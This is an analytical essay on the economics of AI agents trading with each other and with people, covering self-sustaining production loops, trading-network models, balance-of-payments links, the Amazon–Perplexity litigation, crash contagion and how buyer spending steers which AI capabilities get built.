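*B* = *s*ₖ*Y*ₖ + *s*ₐ*Y*ₐ − *T*,

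where *Y*ₖ and *Y*ₐ are the incomes from physical capital and from AI, *s*ₖ and *s*ₐ are the shares of them that owners save, and *T* is the cost of maintaining the system and automating further.

Suppose an economy produces 100, of which 40 goes to owners of physical capital, 30 to owners of AI and 30 to workers. If the owners save half their income, they have 35 to invest. That is enough to sustain automation when *T* is 32, but when *T* is 36, automation still depends on workers' savings. For breakaway to last, *B* must not fall when it is at the minimum required level. More automation can raise *B* even if it makes the economy less productive. Suppose output falls to 98, but AI's share of income rises from 30% to 35% while capital's share remains 40%. The owners now save 36.75, 1.75 more than before, and workers' income falls from 30 to 24.5. *B* rises as long as *T* increases by less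 than 1.75.

This shows that machines could eventually do without workers' savings, but it doesn't show that they could do without people. The model assumes that owners of capital and AI always save and invest a fixed share of their income, whether or not they expect anyone to buy the output. Imas argues that they may not invest if they expect no buyers. The owners in the model could also all be people who expect to spend the money one day.

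An investor who eventually wants to spend the money might still finance a loop for a while. A company that more than doubles its robots in every generation looks like an excellent investment if its shares are easy to sell, and the next buyer may also plan to resell them. Alexander is right that there is no obvious human demand for a permanent loop, but a series of investors could sustain one even if none of them wanted it to be permanent.

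A production loop between AI-run companies could arise by accident only if rules let the companies accept each other's products instead of money, and nobody had both the power and a reason to change those rules. Alexander mentions two pricing programs that reacted to each other until a book about fly genetics was priced at more than $20 million. Raising a price takes no inputs, but a production loop uses them up in every round, so an owner who was paying attention would close it if its products stopped selling.

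Alexander's third exception, entities with their own money, may matter more than he suggests. He imagines a charity that holds 0.1% of the money in the economy and always supports mathematical research. He argues that most of the economy would still serve people because the charity's influence is limited to its share of the money. But that share could grow. In a second set of slides, *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, Korinek lists greater patience as one way machines could gain resources. If everyone earned 5% a year on their wealth, but people spent enough that theirs grew by only 2%, an entity that spent nothing would go from 0.1% of all wealth to half of it in about 240 years. During that time it could not fund any research, and it would have to avoid taxes, lawsuits and bad investments.

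An AI agent with money isn't necessarily such an entity. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that a crypto wallet lets an agent pay without human approval but doesn't make it independent, because its operators can still shut down the model or the servers. People can also own a company without controlling it. Korinek describes large technology companies as possible forerunners of artificial agents because they accumulate wealth and spend heavily on maintaining and improving themselves, while their shareholders have very limited control. Similarly, people could remain Alexander's stockholders of last resort and have little say in what the companies produce.

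### Whether purposes get lost in a long chain

Alexander's hundred-company chain wouldn't need a loop, because every company would have a customer and the last customer would be a person. If each company passed on 99% of the purpose it received from the company before it, 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰) would be left after 100 companies. The other 63% of the last company's effort would serve nobody's needs. Alexander's real example is a proposal to spend millions of dollars building floating platforms halfway between New York and London so that traders could exploit tiny delays in financial data.

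Distortions multiply like this only if they all go in the same direction and nobody corrects them. A hundred independent errors of 1% in random directions typically add up to about 10%, because many cancel out. If customers corrected half of each distortion, 61% of the purpose would remain, and if they corrected nine tenths, 90% would remain.

Customers have good reason to correct distortions that cost them money, and they don't have to understand the whole supply chain to do it. In the earlier bakery example, if the bookkeeping service sent useless reports, the bakery could switch to another one. If the bakery kept paying for the reports, its bread would cost more and its customers could go elsewhere.

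*Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (McAllester, 2026) describes an ideal economy in which machines do all the work but still produce what people are willing to pay for. Only goods sold to people have a market price. Everything else has a "shadow price", which follows from what it contributes to those goods. If people pay $100 for a tonne of steel and never buy robots, a robot that takes 4 tonnes to build is worth $400. The steel company wears out a tenth of a robot per tonne, worth $40, which leaves $60 for the land it mines. If people will pay only $50 for steel, the robot is worth $200 and the land $30. Halving the price of steel halves the value of the land, and the same would be true if there were a hundred production steps between them.

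In McAllester's model, a closed loop has no value. If people don't want steel, robots are worthless too, and mining should stop as soon as people have another use for the land. But the model describes an economy's best state at a single moment, with no investment, and it measures what people want by what they can pay. McAllester warns that any process that runs such an economy in practice must keep pursuing the same goal as conditions change.

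Customers don't correct distortions that earn money. A floating platform could pay for itself by making its owner faster than other traders. In the Magentic experiment, diners' assistants took the first offer, so restaurants would have gained from replying faster even though diners hardly cared about speed. Buyers also can't correct faults they can't see. Clients in the Diagon market paid almost as readily for poor work as for mediocre work, and two agents built on the same model may overlook the same mistake. A long chain may therefore serve people better than a short one if only the long chain's buyers can judge what they get.

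### When strong agents trade only with each other

People could also lose their place in the agent economy because stronger agents have no reason to buy from them. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) models this with a trading network. Each agent, human or AI, spends fixed shares of its money on its own products and on those of others. Every dollar a buyer spends with a particular seller brings the buyer the same benefit. In the next round, sellers spend the money they received. Each agent tries to maximize its average benefit over an unlimited number of rounds.

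With two agents, suppose A spends a share *p* of its money on B's products, and B spends a share *q* on A's. In the long run, what A pays B must equal what B pays A, so A ends up with *q*/(*p* + *q*) of all the money. If A gets a benefit of *a* per dollar from its own products and *b* from B's, its average benefit is

*V* = *q*/(*p* + *q*) × [*pb* + (1 − *p*)*a*].

Suppose B spends everything on A's products, so *q* is 1, and A gets 50% more benefit from B's products than from its own (*a* = 1, *b* = 1.5). If A buys nothing from B, it ends up with all the money and gets a benefit of 1. If A spends everything on B's products, it ends up with half the money and gets a benefit of 0.75, so it does better by not buying them. In equilibrium, the two trade only if each gets at least twice as much from the other's products as from its own. Refusing to trade is also always an equilibrium, because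 an agent that starts buying alone never gets its money back.

By the same reasoning, an agent can do better by buying from a much worse seller. In an example with three agents, the first gets 9.8 per dollar from the second and only 1 from the third. It still does best to spend everything with the third, because the third spends half its money on the first agent's products, while the second spends only 1% of its money on them. The difference is tiny, about 0.274 against 0.271, and Cai and colleagues chose the numbers to illustrate the point.

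The main result for people concerns four agents, two strong and two weak. Every buyer gets more per dollar from either strong agent than from either weak one. A strong agent never buys from a weak one, because it would get more by buying its own products and would keep the money. Any money the weak agents spend with the strong ones therefore never comes back. If the weak pair spent 10% of its money this way each round, it would have half a percent left after 50 rounds. In every equilibrium, strong and weak agents trade only within their own groups, and the strong ones contribute nothing to the weak ones.

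The strong agents have no hostile plans and own nothing that the weak ones need. The result depends on treating quality as a fixed benefit per dollar, so a weak seller can't win customers by cutting its price. Suppose an AI can produce 10 designs or 2 repairs in an hour, while a person can produce 1 of either. The AI gives up 5 designs for each repair it makes, while the person gives up only 1. If the person sells repairs for 3 designs each, both are better off. Economists call this comparative advantage, and such trade would move money back to people.

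Cai and colleagues also leave out dividends, so people can't earn anything by owning the strong agents, and they assume that agents have unlimited patience. If the weak agents get 10 units of value per dollar from a strong agent and 1 from each other, spending everything with the strong agent at once gives them as much as ten rounds of trading among themselves, which might be a good choice for someone who is ill. The researchers plan to study different types of products, a growing money supply and agents that value the present more. Their current result shows how a separate economy of strong agents could form, but it doesn't show that one is likely.

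### What could end a loop

The steel example assumes that every robot produces 10 tonnes however many robots there are. In practice, robots would use up the best ore first. Once a robot produced only 4 tonnes, the amount needed to replace it, the loop would stop growing. Korinek's model has a similar limit because production depends on something in fixed supply, such as land or energy. The number of machines grows until each one earns only its own upkeep, and whoever owns that resource gets the rest. If people own it, they receive the whole surplus, and the machines have nothing left after upkeep, even if no one owns them.

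If machines own the land, people may be worse off than in Cai and colleagues' model, where the weak agents at least keep an economy of their own. Comparative advantage doesn't prevent this, because a person may be able to sell repairs and still not earn enough to pay for food when machines bid up the price of land. Korinek concludes that as machines become more productive, the value of human labour and the number of people both fall toward zero unless one of three conditions holds:

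- machines have no property rights, so people keep everything beyond the machines' upkeep;
- nothing in fixed supply that people need for their own consumption is valuable to machines;
- human labour remains essential for at least one product that machines can't do without.

Economic statistics may not show that people are losing out. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a runaway case in which measured output soars because agents make huge numbers of transactions, but they use up resources and leave less for people. If output rises from 100 to 150 but agents' own use rises from 10 to 80, the amount left for people and investment falls from 90 to 70. The same model has a stable case in which output grows fast enough to cover both the agents' resource use and a large increase in human consumption. Total output would grow in both cases, so human consumption is a more useful measure.

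Competition could also push companies away from serving people, as in the "production web" scenario by the AI researcher Andrew Critch. Even without that pressure, people may lose control of an essential input. In the electricity example, a price of 0.6 gives people the entire surplus, and the robots work for them indefinitely. At 0.3, the loop keeps 3 tonnes from every robot and can use them to build a power station. If generating its own electricity takes less than 0.3 tonnes of steel per tonne produced, the loop can sustain itself without buying any electricity from people.

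## How the agent economy is connected to the human economy

An AI-run enterprise that can't generate its own electricity has to buy it from people, so it needs a source of money. Payments like this connect the agent economy to the human economy, as do wages, dividends, shop sales and competition for the same chips. A boom or crash in either economy can spread to the other through any of these links.

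### Planned or unplanned, open or sealed

Tomašev and colleagues use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets where agents trade. They classify these economies by origin and openness. An intentional economy is designed, perhaps for an experiment, while an emergent one grows out of many separate decisions to use agents. Either kind may be permeable (open to the human economy) or impermeable (sealed from it), and real cases fall somewhere between the two extremes.

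| | Open to the human economy | Sealed from it |
|---|---|---|
| Designed | The real market in Anthropic's Project Deal, where agents traded employees' belongings | The *Economy of Minds* auction, where agents bid play money |
| Unplanned | Assistants such as Muse shopping on ordinary websites | Agents on a company's private network that start swapping spare computing time (hypothetical) |

An unplanned, open agent economy, which Tomašev and colleagues expect by default, would in practice just be agents taking part in the existing economy. An unplanned, sealed one is the hardest kind to find. The worlds that Zhang and Shang simulated come closest, but the researchers set up everything except the agents' dealings. A boundary could also form without anyone designing it if people and AI systems found it difficult to do business with each other.

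A fully sealed agent economy would be useless. If its agents designed a better battery, nobody outside could buy it or read the design, and the agents couldn't pay for the computers they run on. Even the play-money auction wasn't fully sealed, because researchers supplied the compute and learned from the results. A test market has to release information, even if its money and contracts stay inside.

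Tomašev and colleagues call permeability a collective property because it results from many people's choices and no single actor controls it. Suppose ten exchanges each earn $2 million a year by converting agents' credits into dollars. If nine stop because they fear a crash, the agents can all use the tenth, which now earns up to $20 million. The nine have given up their income without making the boundary any less open. Each exchange might prefer that all ten stop, but none gains by stopping alone. A sealed or partly sealed economy therefore requires coordination, while an open one can develop without it.

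### The agent economy as a trading partner

We can treat the agent economy like a foreign country and add up the payments that cross its border. If its cash reserves stay the same, money going out must equal money coming in:

payments to people for inputs + dividends and interest = sales to people + new investment and loans

Trade between agents cancels out, because one agent's spending is another's income. The two sides would still have to balance whether agents sold each other $1 billion of services or $1 trillion.

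Suppose AI-run enterprises sell people $40 billion of goods and services a year and buy $90 billion of inputs from them, such as labour, electricity and chips. The enterprises pay no dividends, and investors cover the $50 billion difference. If investment stops, the enterprises have to buy less or sell more. They could delay this by spending cash reserves or selling assets, but only until those ran out.

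How painful the adjustment is depends on what the $90 billion was paying for.

| | Profitable and expanding | Losing money on each sale |
|---|---|---|
| Sales to people | $40 billion | $40 billion |
| Inputs needed for those sales | $32 billion | $60 billion |
| Inputs for expansion | $58 billion | $30 billion |
| Needed from investors | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| Result if investment and expansion both stop | $8 billion left to pay out | $20 billion short |

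In the first case, the enterprises can stop building and cover their expenses from sales. In the second, they also have to cut the cost of their inputs by a third or raise prices by half without losing customers. Selling less at the same prices would only reduce the loss. Observers who knew only the totals couldn't tell the two cases apart.

In either case, once the accounts balance without investors, people receive about $50 billion a year less than before. Some of them will also buy less from the agents. If they had been spending 10% of that income on agents' products, sales and payments would both settle at about $34 billion rather than $40 billion.

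The form of investment matters too. If the $50 billion is a loan at 8%, the enterprises owe $4 billion in interest the following year. To keep buying $90 billion of inputs, they need $54 billion of new money that year and $58.3 billion the year after. Shareholders can't demand a fixed payment, but they may stop investing if they stop expecting a profit.

The accounts also have to balance if the agent economy sells more than it buys. If it has $90 billion of sales and $40 billion of purchases, the remaining $50 billion could go to people as dividends. If the enterprises kept it instead, they could lend it to people or buy land and shares from them. People would pay the agent economy interest, rent and dividends in later years. A surplus could therefore reduce people's control more than a deficit would, even though a deficit looks less healthy.

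### Selling to people and hiring them

People already buy a lot of goods through agents. According to Mark Zuckerberg's figures in Mint's *Amazon wants shoppers to use Alexa, not Meta's Muse*, more than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up Muse in its first weeks, over a quarter of them used it for shopping, and the average purchase exceeded $200. If each of these shoppers made one purchase of that size, they spent over $500 million in total. Amazon says more than 400 million customers used its assistant, Alexa for Shopping, over the past year.

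Most of this money pays for ordinary goods from human-run companies. Only payments for the agent's services could count as sales by the agent economy, and the shopper may not pay anything for them. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that advertising might pay for agents, or that companies might include them with phones or delivery services. They also point out that demand for agents is derived demand, since people want an agent to do tasks like compiling prices for gas grills only for the sake of the results.

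Whether people should buy from AI may depend on where the money goes next, as in the trading network of Cai and colleagues. *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (2026) gives a smaller example with two people and an AI agent that buys only from itself. The first person gets a benefit of 100 for each unit of money spent on the AI, but only 5 for each unit spent on the second person. The second person gets 80 from the AI and 100 from the first. In equilibrium, the two people still trade with each other, because money spent on the AI never comes back to them.

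This reasoning works best with only two people. In a group of a million, someone who spends a dollar with a neighbour can't expect much of it to return in a reasonable time, and would probably buy from the AI instead. If everyone did this, money would drain out of the human economy even though each person's choice was sensible. The drain would stop if the AI bought inputs from people or paid them dividends.

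Money can return to the human economy through wages, as it does when Andon Market pays its shop staff. But AI-run enterprises can also reduce wages elsewhere. Suppose a firm pays ten bookkeepers $50,000 each, then replaces them with an AI service that charges $100,000 and pays one person $50,000 to check the accounts. Total wages fall from $500,000 to $50,000, and the other $50,000 of the fee goes toward the service's remaining costs and profit. The firm saves $400,000, which it can pass on to its owners or customers. Most of the money stays in the human economy, but nine people lose their jobs and the wages that came with them.

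Tomašev and colleagues consider job losses perhaps the most significant challenge of an open agent economy. They expect new jobs to appear eventually, but they also expect a disruptive transition and possibly lower wages for people whose skills agents can replace. A company that automates its own accounting may cut the same jobs, so the risk doesn't depend on agents trading with each other.

### Electricity, chips and land

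AI-run enterprises can raise people's costs without buying from them or selling to them. Suppose a region's power stations can supply 1,000 megawatts. Data centres use 100, and households and other businesses use 900, at a price of $50 per megawatt-hour. The data centres then expand and will buy 200 megawatts at any price, which leaves 800 for everyone else. If those other users cut their use by only about 2% for each 10% rise in price, the price rises to about $90. They then pay 60% more in total for 11% less electricity.

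Higher electricity prices benefit the people who own power stations, but a household that owns no shares in them just gets a bigger bill. Over time, higher prices give companies a reason to build more power stations, which brings prices back down. Memory chips pose a similar problem, because manufacturers can often use the same factories to make memory for AI servers or for phones and laptops, and new factories take years to build. Nobody can expand the supply of land in this way, but companies can build data centres in many places, so they compete with people mainly for sites with a strong grid connection.

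Figures on AI's electricity use, chip purchases and data-centre construction measure AI as a whole. They include chatbots, model training, and software that companies run for their own use, none of which requires agents to trade. Hodge estimates that identifiable payments by agents total only a few thousand dollars a month, so trade between agents probably accounts for a tiny part of any increase in phone or electricity prices that AI causes in 2026.

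That could change if agents start to bargain on a large scale. Tomašev and colleagues imagine "high-frequency negotiation", in which assistants haggle faster and faster to get their users the best deal. Shahidi and colleagues add that if agents perform better with more compute, the cost of running them may rise with the value of the deal. Suppose a buyer's agent and a seller's agent each use $1 of compute to haggle over a $100 table. If both spend $5 instead and remain evenly matched, the price of the table stays about the same, but together they spend $8 more on chips and electricity.

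Agents also impose costs on the websites they visit. A person might look at five shops before buying a grill, while an agent could check 500, and the sites' owners pay for the extra traffic. Shahidi and colleagues describe how Cloudflare, a company that helps websites manage traffic, lets owners charge agents for crawling their sites. A charge that matches the cost would discourage agents from making requests worth less to their users than they cost the site.

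### Capital and money

Investors link the two economies because they choose whether to put their money into AI or elsewhere. If they put more into AI and total savings stay the same, other borrowers have to offer higher interest rates. Someone with an interest-only mortgage of $300,000 pays an extra $3,000 a year if the rate rises from 5% to 6%. Higher returns may attract more savings, which would reduce the effect. People whose pensions hold AI shares can also lose money on them, even if they never use an agent.

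The money agents use also links the two economies. Many of the automatic payments described earlier use stablecoins pegged to the dollar. The issuer of such a coin typically keeps reserves so that holders can exchange it for dollars. Suppose agents hold $10 billion of a coin, and the model they share misreads a news report as saying that the issuer is bankrupt. If the agents redeem $6 billion within an hour, the issuer may have to sell government bonds from its reserves quickly, which could lower the price for everyone else selling them, including people who have never heard of the coin.

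### Platforms that admit or block agents

An agent with money to spend still needs access to shops, and in the US the rules on that access are in dispute. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional AI assistant that can shop for its user. According to Judge Smith's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026), the assistant takes screenshots of an Amazon page on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that the company's AI products weren't allowed to use Amazon's store. Perplexity chose not to send a signal that would have identified the agent and let Amazon block it.

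Amazon sued Perplexity over its AI shopping tools in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. A district judge ordered a temporary ban in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit appeals court overturned it on 4 August. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* calls this the first federal appeals ruling on whether agents acting for users can legally access online platforms.

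The federal law applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, which Smith takes to mean a person or an organisation. The assistant is only a tool, and Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly, so the user is the one accessing Amazon, with the assistant's help. The law is also mainly criminal, so courts resolve ambiguities against liability. On Amazon's reading, ordinary shoppers could face prosecution for helping Perplexity.

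Smith's narrow ruling leaves open whether Perplexity would be liable on different facts, for example if it had more control over the assistant, and does not address other kinds of claim. A footnote notes that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

Amazon has since relied more on those terms. The appeals court left its ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Ten days later Amazon began blocking Muse, after Meta refused to remove the store from the app. A pop-up told shoppers that an unauthorised agent violated conditions they had agreed to (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity that also relied on contract law. In December a judge dismissed parts of it but allowed the claims about Perplexity's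 assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026).

Amazon has some reasonable objections to outside agents. It says that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and seems to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse can use passwords without seeing them. Amazon's spokesperson compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which she says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

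But Amazon also has money at stake. Perplexity argues that Amazon wants to keep Perplexity's agent out because agents "don't have eyeballs" to see advertising. EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites* reports Amazon's complaint that AI traffic forces it to filter out fraudulent ad views before it charges advertisers. If Amazon charges $10 per 1,000 views and agents account for 100 of them, it has to find those 100 and charge only $9. Agents can therefore disrupt the human market for advertising without buying anything. However, Mint reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said outside agents weren't responsible for the company's weaker-than-expected advertising results in the third quarter.

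Shahidi and colleagues, one of whom works for Amazon, distinguish between "bring-your-own" agents, which the user takes from shop to shop, and "bowling-shoe" agents, which the shop provides. A shop's own agent has better access to the shop's data and may do a better job there, but it can steer customers toward what the shop wants to sell. Amazon is promoting its own agent, Alexa for Shopping. CNA's *Amazon rolls out text-based shopping through Alexa* reports that selected customers can now text the assistant to have it complete purchases for them. Amazon's CEO, Andy Jassy, says US customers who shop with the assistant spend 50% more per order. The assistant may encourage spending, or people who already spend more may be more likely to use it.

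Amazon can close its own store to outside agents, but it can't keep them out of retail, because Walmart, Best Buy and Shopify have partnered with Meta. If Muse's users buy elsewhere, Amazon loses sales. If they switch to Alexa, other retailers have a reason to build their own agents. This fits the view that no single actor controls permeability, though some actors matter far more than others. Amazon's decision to block Muse may change where millions of people shop, while the same decision by a small shop would change almost nothing.

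### How a crash could spread

Tomašev and colleagues use the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which they say trading algorithms are thought to have triggered, as a warning. That afternoon, the main US share indices fell by 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. A study they cite, by Kirilenko and colleagues, found that a large automated programme was selling stock-index futures very fast, and that the high-frequency traders in that market kept trading in their usual way as prices fell. Programs can therefore take part in a crash without malfunctioning.

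The recovery depended partly on rules that agent markets may lack. According to the US regulators' report, an automatic five-second pause in futures trading gave buyers time to return, and prices then began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled trades made at prices at least 60% away from earlier levels. Many of the agent payment systems described earlier have no such remedy because their payments are final.

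Physical goods are also harder to restore than share prices. Suppose agents order flour for a town's bakeries, and a faulty data feed shows the price tripling for ten minutes. The agents all run on the same model, so they all cancel the next morning's deliveries. The price is back to normal before any baker notices, but the mill has already sent its lorries elsewhere. The town still has plenty of bread if agents buy for 1% of its bakeries, but it has a shortage if they buy for 60%. Tomašev and colleagues likewise say that how well an agent economy can be insulated depends on the share of all economic activity that passes through it.

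Shocks can also start in the human economy. The profitable enterprises had $8 billion left after paying $32 billion for inputs. If $8 billion of those inputs is electricity and its price rises by 80%, as in the regional example, they pay $6.4 billion more and lose most of their surplus. A recession that cuts their sales would have a similar effect. They might then buy fewer services from other agents, and the loss would spread along the supply chain.

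To contain such shocks, Tomašev and colleagues propose automated overseers that can immediately freeze a malfunctioning agent or hold back a payment. A second automated system would examine the problem, and human experts would handle only the hardest cases. The main advantage is speed, since a person can't react to a crash that lasts seconds. The main drawback is false alarms, because freezing one agent may stop the businesses that depend on it, and in a deep supply chain the damage can spread far. A short pause for everyone, as in 2010, avoids the need to identify the faulty agent but also stops the agents that are working well.

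### A separate currency as a buffer

Tomašev and colleagues also suggest that agents could trade in their own currency, which would partly insulate the human economy from their high-speed transactions. People and agents could exchange it for ordinary money, with some human oversight. A strict version would ban exchange, as with some community currencies that can be spent only locally, and a looser version would set a fairly low limit on the amount exchanged.

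Suppose the enterprises in the accounts example use credits, and every payment to people has to go through an official exchange. They pay people $90 billion a year, or about $247 million a day, so the exchange limits conversions of credits into dollars to $250 million a day. If a rumour then makes agents holding $5 billion of credits all want dollars, converting everything would take at least 20 days, whereas without the limit they could try to do it in an afternoon. The delay gives people time to find out whether the rumour is true.

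During those 20 days, however, agents trying to withdraw their money compete for the same $250 million with enterprises that need it for electricity bills and wages. A lower limit would contain a panic better but would interrupt normal trade. Human overseers could give priority to genuine purchases, but agents would then have a reason to disguise withdrawals as purchases.

The shock can also reach the human economy through the exchange rate. If the credit falls from $1 to 40 cents, a power company that has accepted 10,000 credits for electricity can get only $4,000 for them. It will probably insist on dollars next time. A fixed exchange rate would protect the power company only if someone had enough dollars to pay that rate to everyone who wanted to convert their credits.

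Getting agents to use the currency is also a problem, because dollar stablecoins already exist and most businesses would prefer money they can spend anywhere. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that better records and easier coordination between certified agents could attract users to a sandbox, but unofficial exchanges could still get around the limit. They also suggest several specialised currencies, so that a failure in one is less likely to spread to the rest. But agents would have little reason to use separate currencies if a single dollar coin worked everywhere.

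A separate currency could slow a financial panic if the limit held. It would do much less about other shocks. The bakeries would still not get their flour, even if the agents had ordered it in credits. And if the power company accepted credits for the data centres' 200 megawatts, households and other businesses would still have only 800 megawatts left.

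## How buyers' money steers which AI capabilities get built

Money that crosses between the two economies also influences what AI developers build next. A developer has limited compute, so it has to decide whether its next model should write better software, explain things more clearly or bargain harder with other agents. People and AI-run enterprises may want different improvements, and if agents become the bigger customers, developers could focus mainly on the improvements agents pay for.

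### From sales to training and back

Suppose a developer earned $8 billion this year from a programming assistant and $2 billion from a customer-service assistant. It expects programming to remain the larger market, so it spends most of next year's training budget there. Its engineers write thousands of practice tasks with automatic tests, and the model is rewarded for each program that passes. The new model is much better at programming and slightly better at customer service. Software companies buy more of it while call centres buy about as much as before, so the developer spends an even larger share of the following year's budget on programming.

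This circle can break if the developer ignores its sales figures because its founders or investors want something else, or if practice at programming helps with customer service just as much. It can also break if customers don't notice an improvement, like the participants in Project Deal who couldn't tell that a weaker agent had bargained for them. Hadfield and Koh expect market forces to drive the design and deployment of AI agents, but leave the question of which types of agent competition favours to future research.

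Benchmarks can strengthen this cycle. OpenAI's GDPval tests models on tasks from paid occupations, so training a model to score well on it also prepares the model for work that employers pay for. If agents became important buyers, developers would have a reason to also test for skills that agents pay for, such as haggling with other agents.

### Directed technical change

In *Directed Technical Change*, Acemoglu (2001) asked which kinds of technology profit-seeking firms would choose to improve, whereas economists often treat technology as a single quantity that rises over time. In his model, the market-size effect draws research toward technologies that complement an abundant input, because they have more users. The price effect draws it toward technologies that complement a scarce input, because the goods made with them sell for more.

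The theory can explain why the wage advantage of American college graduates grew, very rapidly from the late 1970s, even though their share of the workforce rose for decades. The greater supply of graduates should have reduced that advantage. On Acemoglu's account, it also enlarged the market for technologies that graduates use, so firms developed more of these technologies, which raised the demand for graduates.

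Acemoglu (2016), in *14.452 Economic Growth*, a set of lecture slides, gives a compact formula for the relative profit of two kinds of innovation. His inputs are skilled and unskilled workers, but we can replace them with AI agents and people. Let *z* be the number of agents relative to the number of people, and *p* the price of what agents produce relative to the price of what people produce. A new technology for agents then earns *v* times as much as a new technology for people, where

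*v* = *p*^(1/*β*) × *z*.

Here *β* is the share of each sector's income that goes to whoever does the work rather than to the suppliers of technology. The first factor is the price effect and the second is the market-size effect.

When agents multiply, *z* rises, but *p* falls because agents produce more and their products become cheaper. The net effect on *v* depends on the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which measures how easily agents' work can replace people's. If employers respond to a 1% rise in the relative cost of people by using 2% more agents per person, *σ* is 2. Working out *p* and putting it into the formula shows that, for a given set of existing technologies, *v* is proportional to *z*^((*σ* − 1)/*σ*). The table shows what happens when the number of agents per person doubles.

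| Elasticity of substitution (*σ*) | Price effect | Market-size effect | Relative profit from technology for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 0.25 | × 2 | × 0.5 |
| 1 | × 0.5 | × 2 | Unchanged |
| 2 | × 0.71 | × 2 | × 1.41 |
| 4 | × 0.84 | × 2 | × 1.68 |

The market-size effect is therefore stronger than the price effect if *σ* is above 1, and weaker if *σ* is below 1. Substitution may be easy in translation, since many customers will accept either a person's work or an agent's. It may be harder in software if people have to check what agents write. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (2026), Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review AI-generated work instead of writing code line by line. If agents produce more code than people can review, a tool that speeds up reviewing could be more profitable than one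 that speeds up writing.

A tool for human reviewers doesn't necessarily raise the demand for reviewers, though. If it lets one reviewer check the work of ten agents instead of five, the company may want more agents without wanting more reviewers. In Acemoglu's model, when an input becomes more abundant, new technology always raises the demand for it relative to the other input. If the two inputs are hard to substitute for each other, the technology does this by improving the scarce one.

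If *σ* is above 2, research responds strongly enough that, in the long run, having more agents per person raises an agent's earnings relative to a person's instead of lowering them as usual. These relative earnings are proportional to *z*^(*σ* − 2), where *z* is the number of agents per person. At a *σ* of 3, doubling *z* eventually doubles an agent's relative earnings.

In the model, some technologies can also be easier to improve than others. Suppose a dollar of research produces twice as many improvements for agents as for people, and *σ* is 2. The long-run stock of technologies for agents, relative to those for people, is then four times what it would be if research were equally productive for both. A developer might therefore concentrate on agents even if they weren't an especially large market.

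This model fits AI imperfectly. It assumes that each technology serves only one group, but a single language model can serve both. It also predicts that all research goes to the lagging technology until the two balance again, but real laboratories work on many things at once. The formula is a better guide to the direction of the profit incentive than to its size.

### When agents become the larger market

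Suppose people and human-run firms spend $60 billion a year on AI, and their spending grows 50% a year. Suppose also that agents buying for AI-run enterprises spend $10 billion a year, and their spending triples each year. These figures are hypothetical, and $10 billion is far more than anyone has measured such agents spending.

| Year | Human buyers | Agent buyers | Agents' share |
|---|---|---|---|
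| 0 | $60 billion | $10 billion | 14% |
| 1 | $90 billion | $30 billion | 25% |
| 2 | $135 billion | $90 billion | 40% |
| 3 | $203 billion | $270 billion | 57% |
| 4 | $304 billion | $810 billion | 73% |

Agents' spending starts at a sixth of people's, and that ratio doubles every year. The two are equal after log₂ 6, or about 2.6, years, when each is about $171 billion.

Developers would have reason to pay attention to agents well before then. Suppose a new capability takes a year to develop and then sells for three years. If the developer starts work in year 0, people would spend $428 billion over the three years of sales and agents would spend $390 billion, even though agents spend only a sixth as much as people in year 0. If the developer starts a year later, the figures are $641 billion and $1,170 billion.

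These dollar totals already combine the price and market-size effects, but they don't account for competition. If 200 products share the human buyers' $60 billion and only ten share the agents' $10 billion, the average product earns $300 million from people and $1 billion from agents. A newcomer might then do better to build for agents right away.

The crossover date also depends heavily on the growth rates. If agents' spending only doubles each year, it takes 6.2 years to match people's. If it triples each year for two years and then grows at the same rate as people's, it never catches up and stays at two thirds of people's spending.

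### What people and agents might pay for

People and agents would both pay for accuracy and low prices, but would probably value other qualities differently. A person may like an assistant that explains its reasoning clearly, has good taste or is pleasant to talk to. An agent that buys data thousands of times a day has no use for pleasant conversation, but it needs answers in a fixed format from a service that is rarely offline. It may also favor qualities that matter little to anyone, as the assistants in the Magentic experiment did when they chose the fastest reply.

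Agents might also pay for abilities that people can't use. Hadfield and Koh describe Tennenholtz's work on programs that can read each other's code. Two such programs can cooperate even in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, because each can check that the other's code will cooperate in return. People can't prove their intentions to a stranger this way. A developer that made an agent's future behaviour easy to verify might therefore find more demand among agents than among people, although people who own agents would benefit from their agents' deals.

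Human buyers don't always want what is good for other people. Hadfield and Koh raise the possibility that a developer could sell pricing agents that are good at keeping prices above the competitive level. Shops would pay more for such an agent, and their customers would pay higher prices. Human owners' money would then steer AI development toward a harmful capability, even if no buyer were an AI-run business.

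Agents' spending may also still reflect what people want, because much of it is derived demand. Suppose a person who wants a holiday pays $100 to an AI travel service. The service pays $80 to a booking agent, which pays $60 to a data agent. All the money came from the person, but agents have spent $140 to the person's $100, which makes agents look like the larger market. If the booking agent instead pays $70 to a broker, which pays the data agent $60, agents' spending rises to $210 while the person's stays at $100. Longer supply chains could therefore produce the crossover in the example above without reducing human influence over total spending.

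But people's wishes can determine how much agents spend without determining what they choose. Suppose someone asks a coding agent to build a booking website. The agent needs a database and picks one whose manual is easy for language models to read, and the customer never learns which one. If most coding agents do this, database companies will write their manuals for language models. This may be harmless or even useful, but if agents choose slower or less secure databases, the companies have less reason to fix these faults until customers notice.

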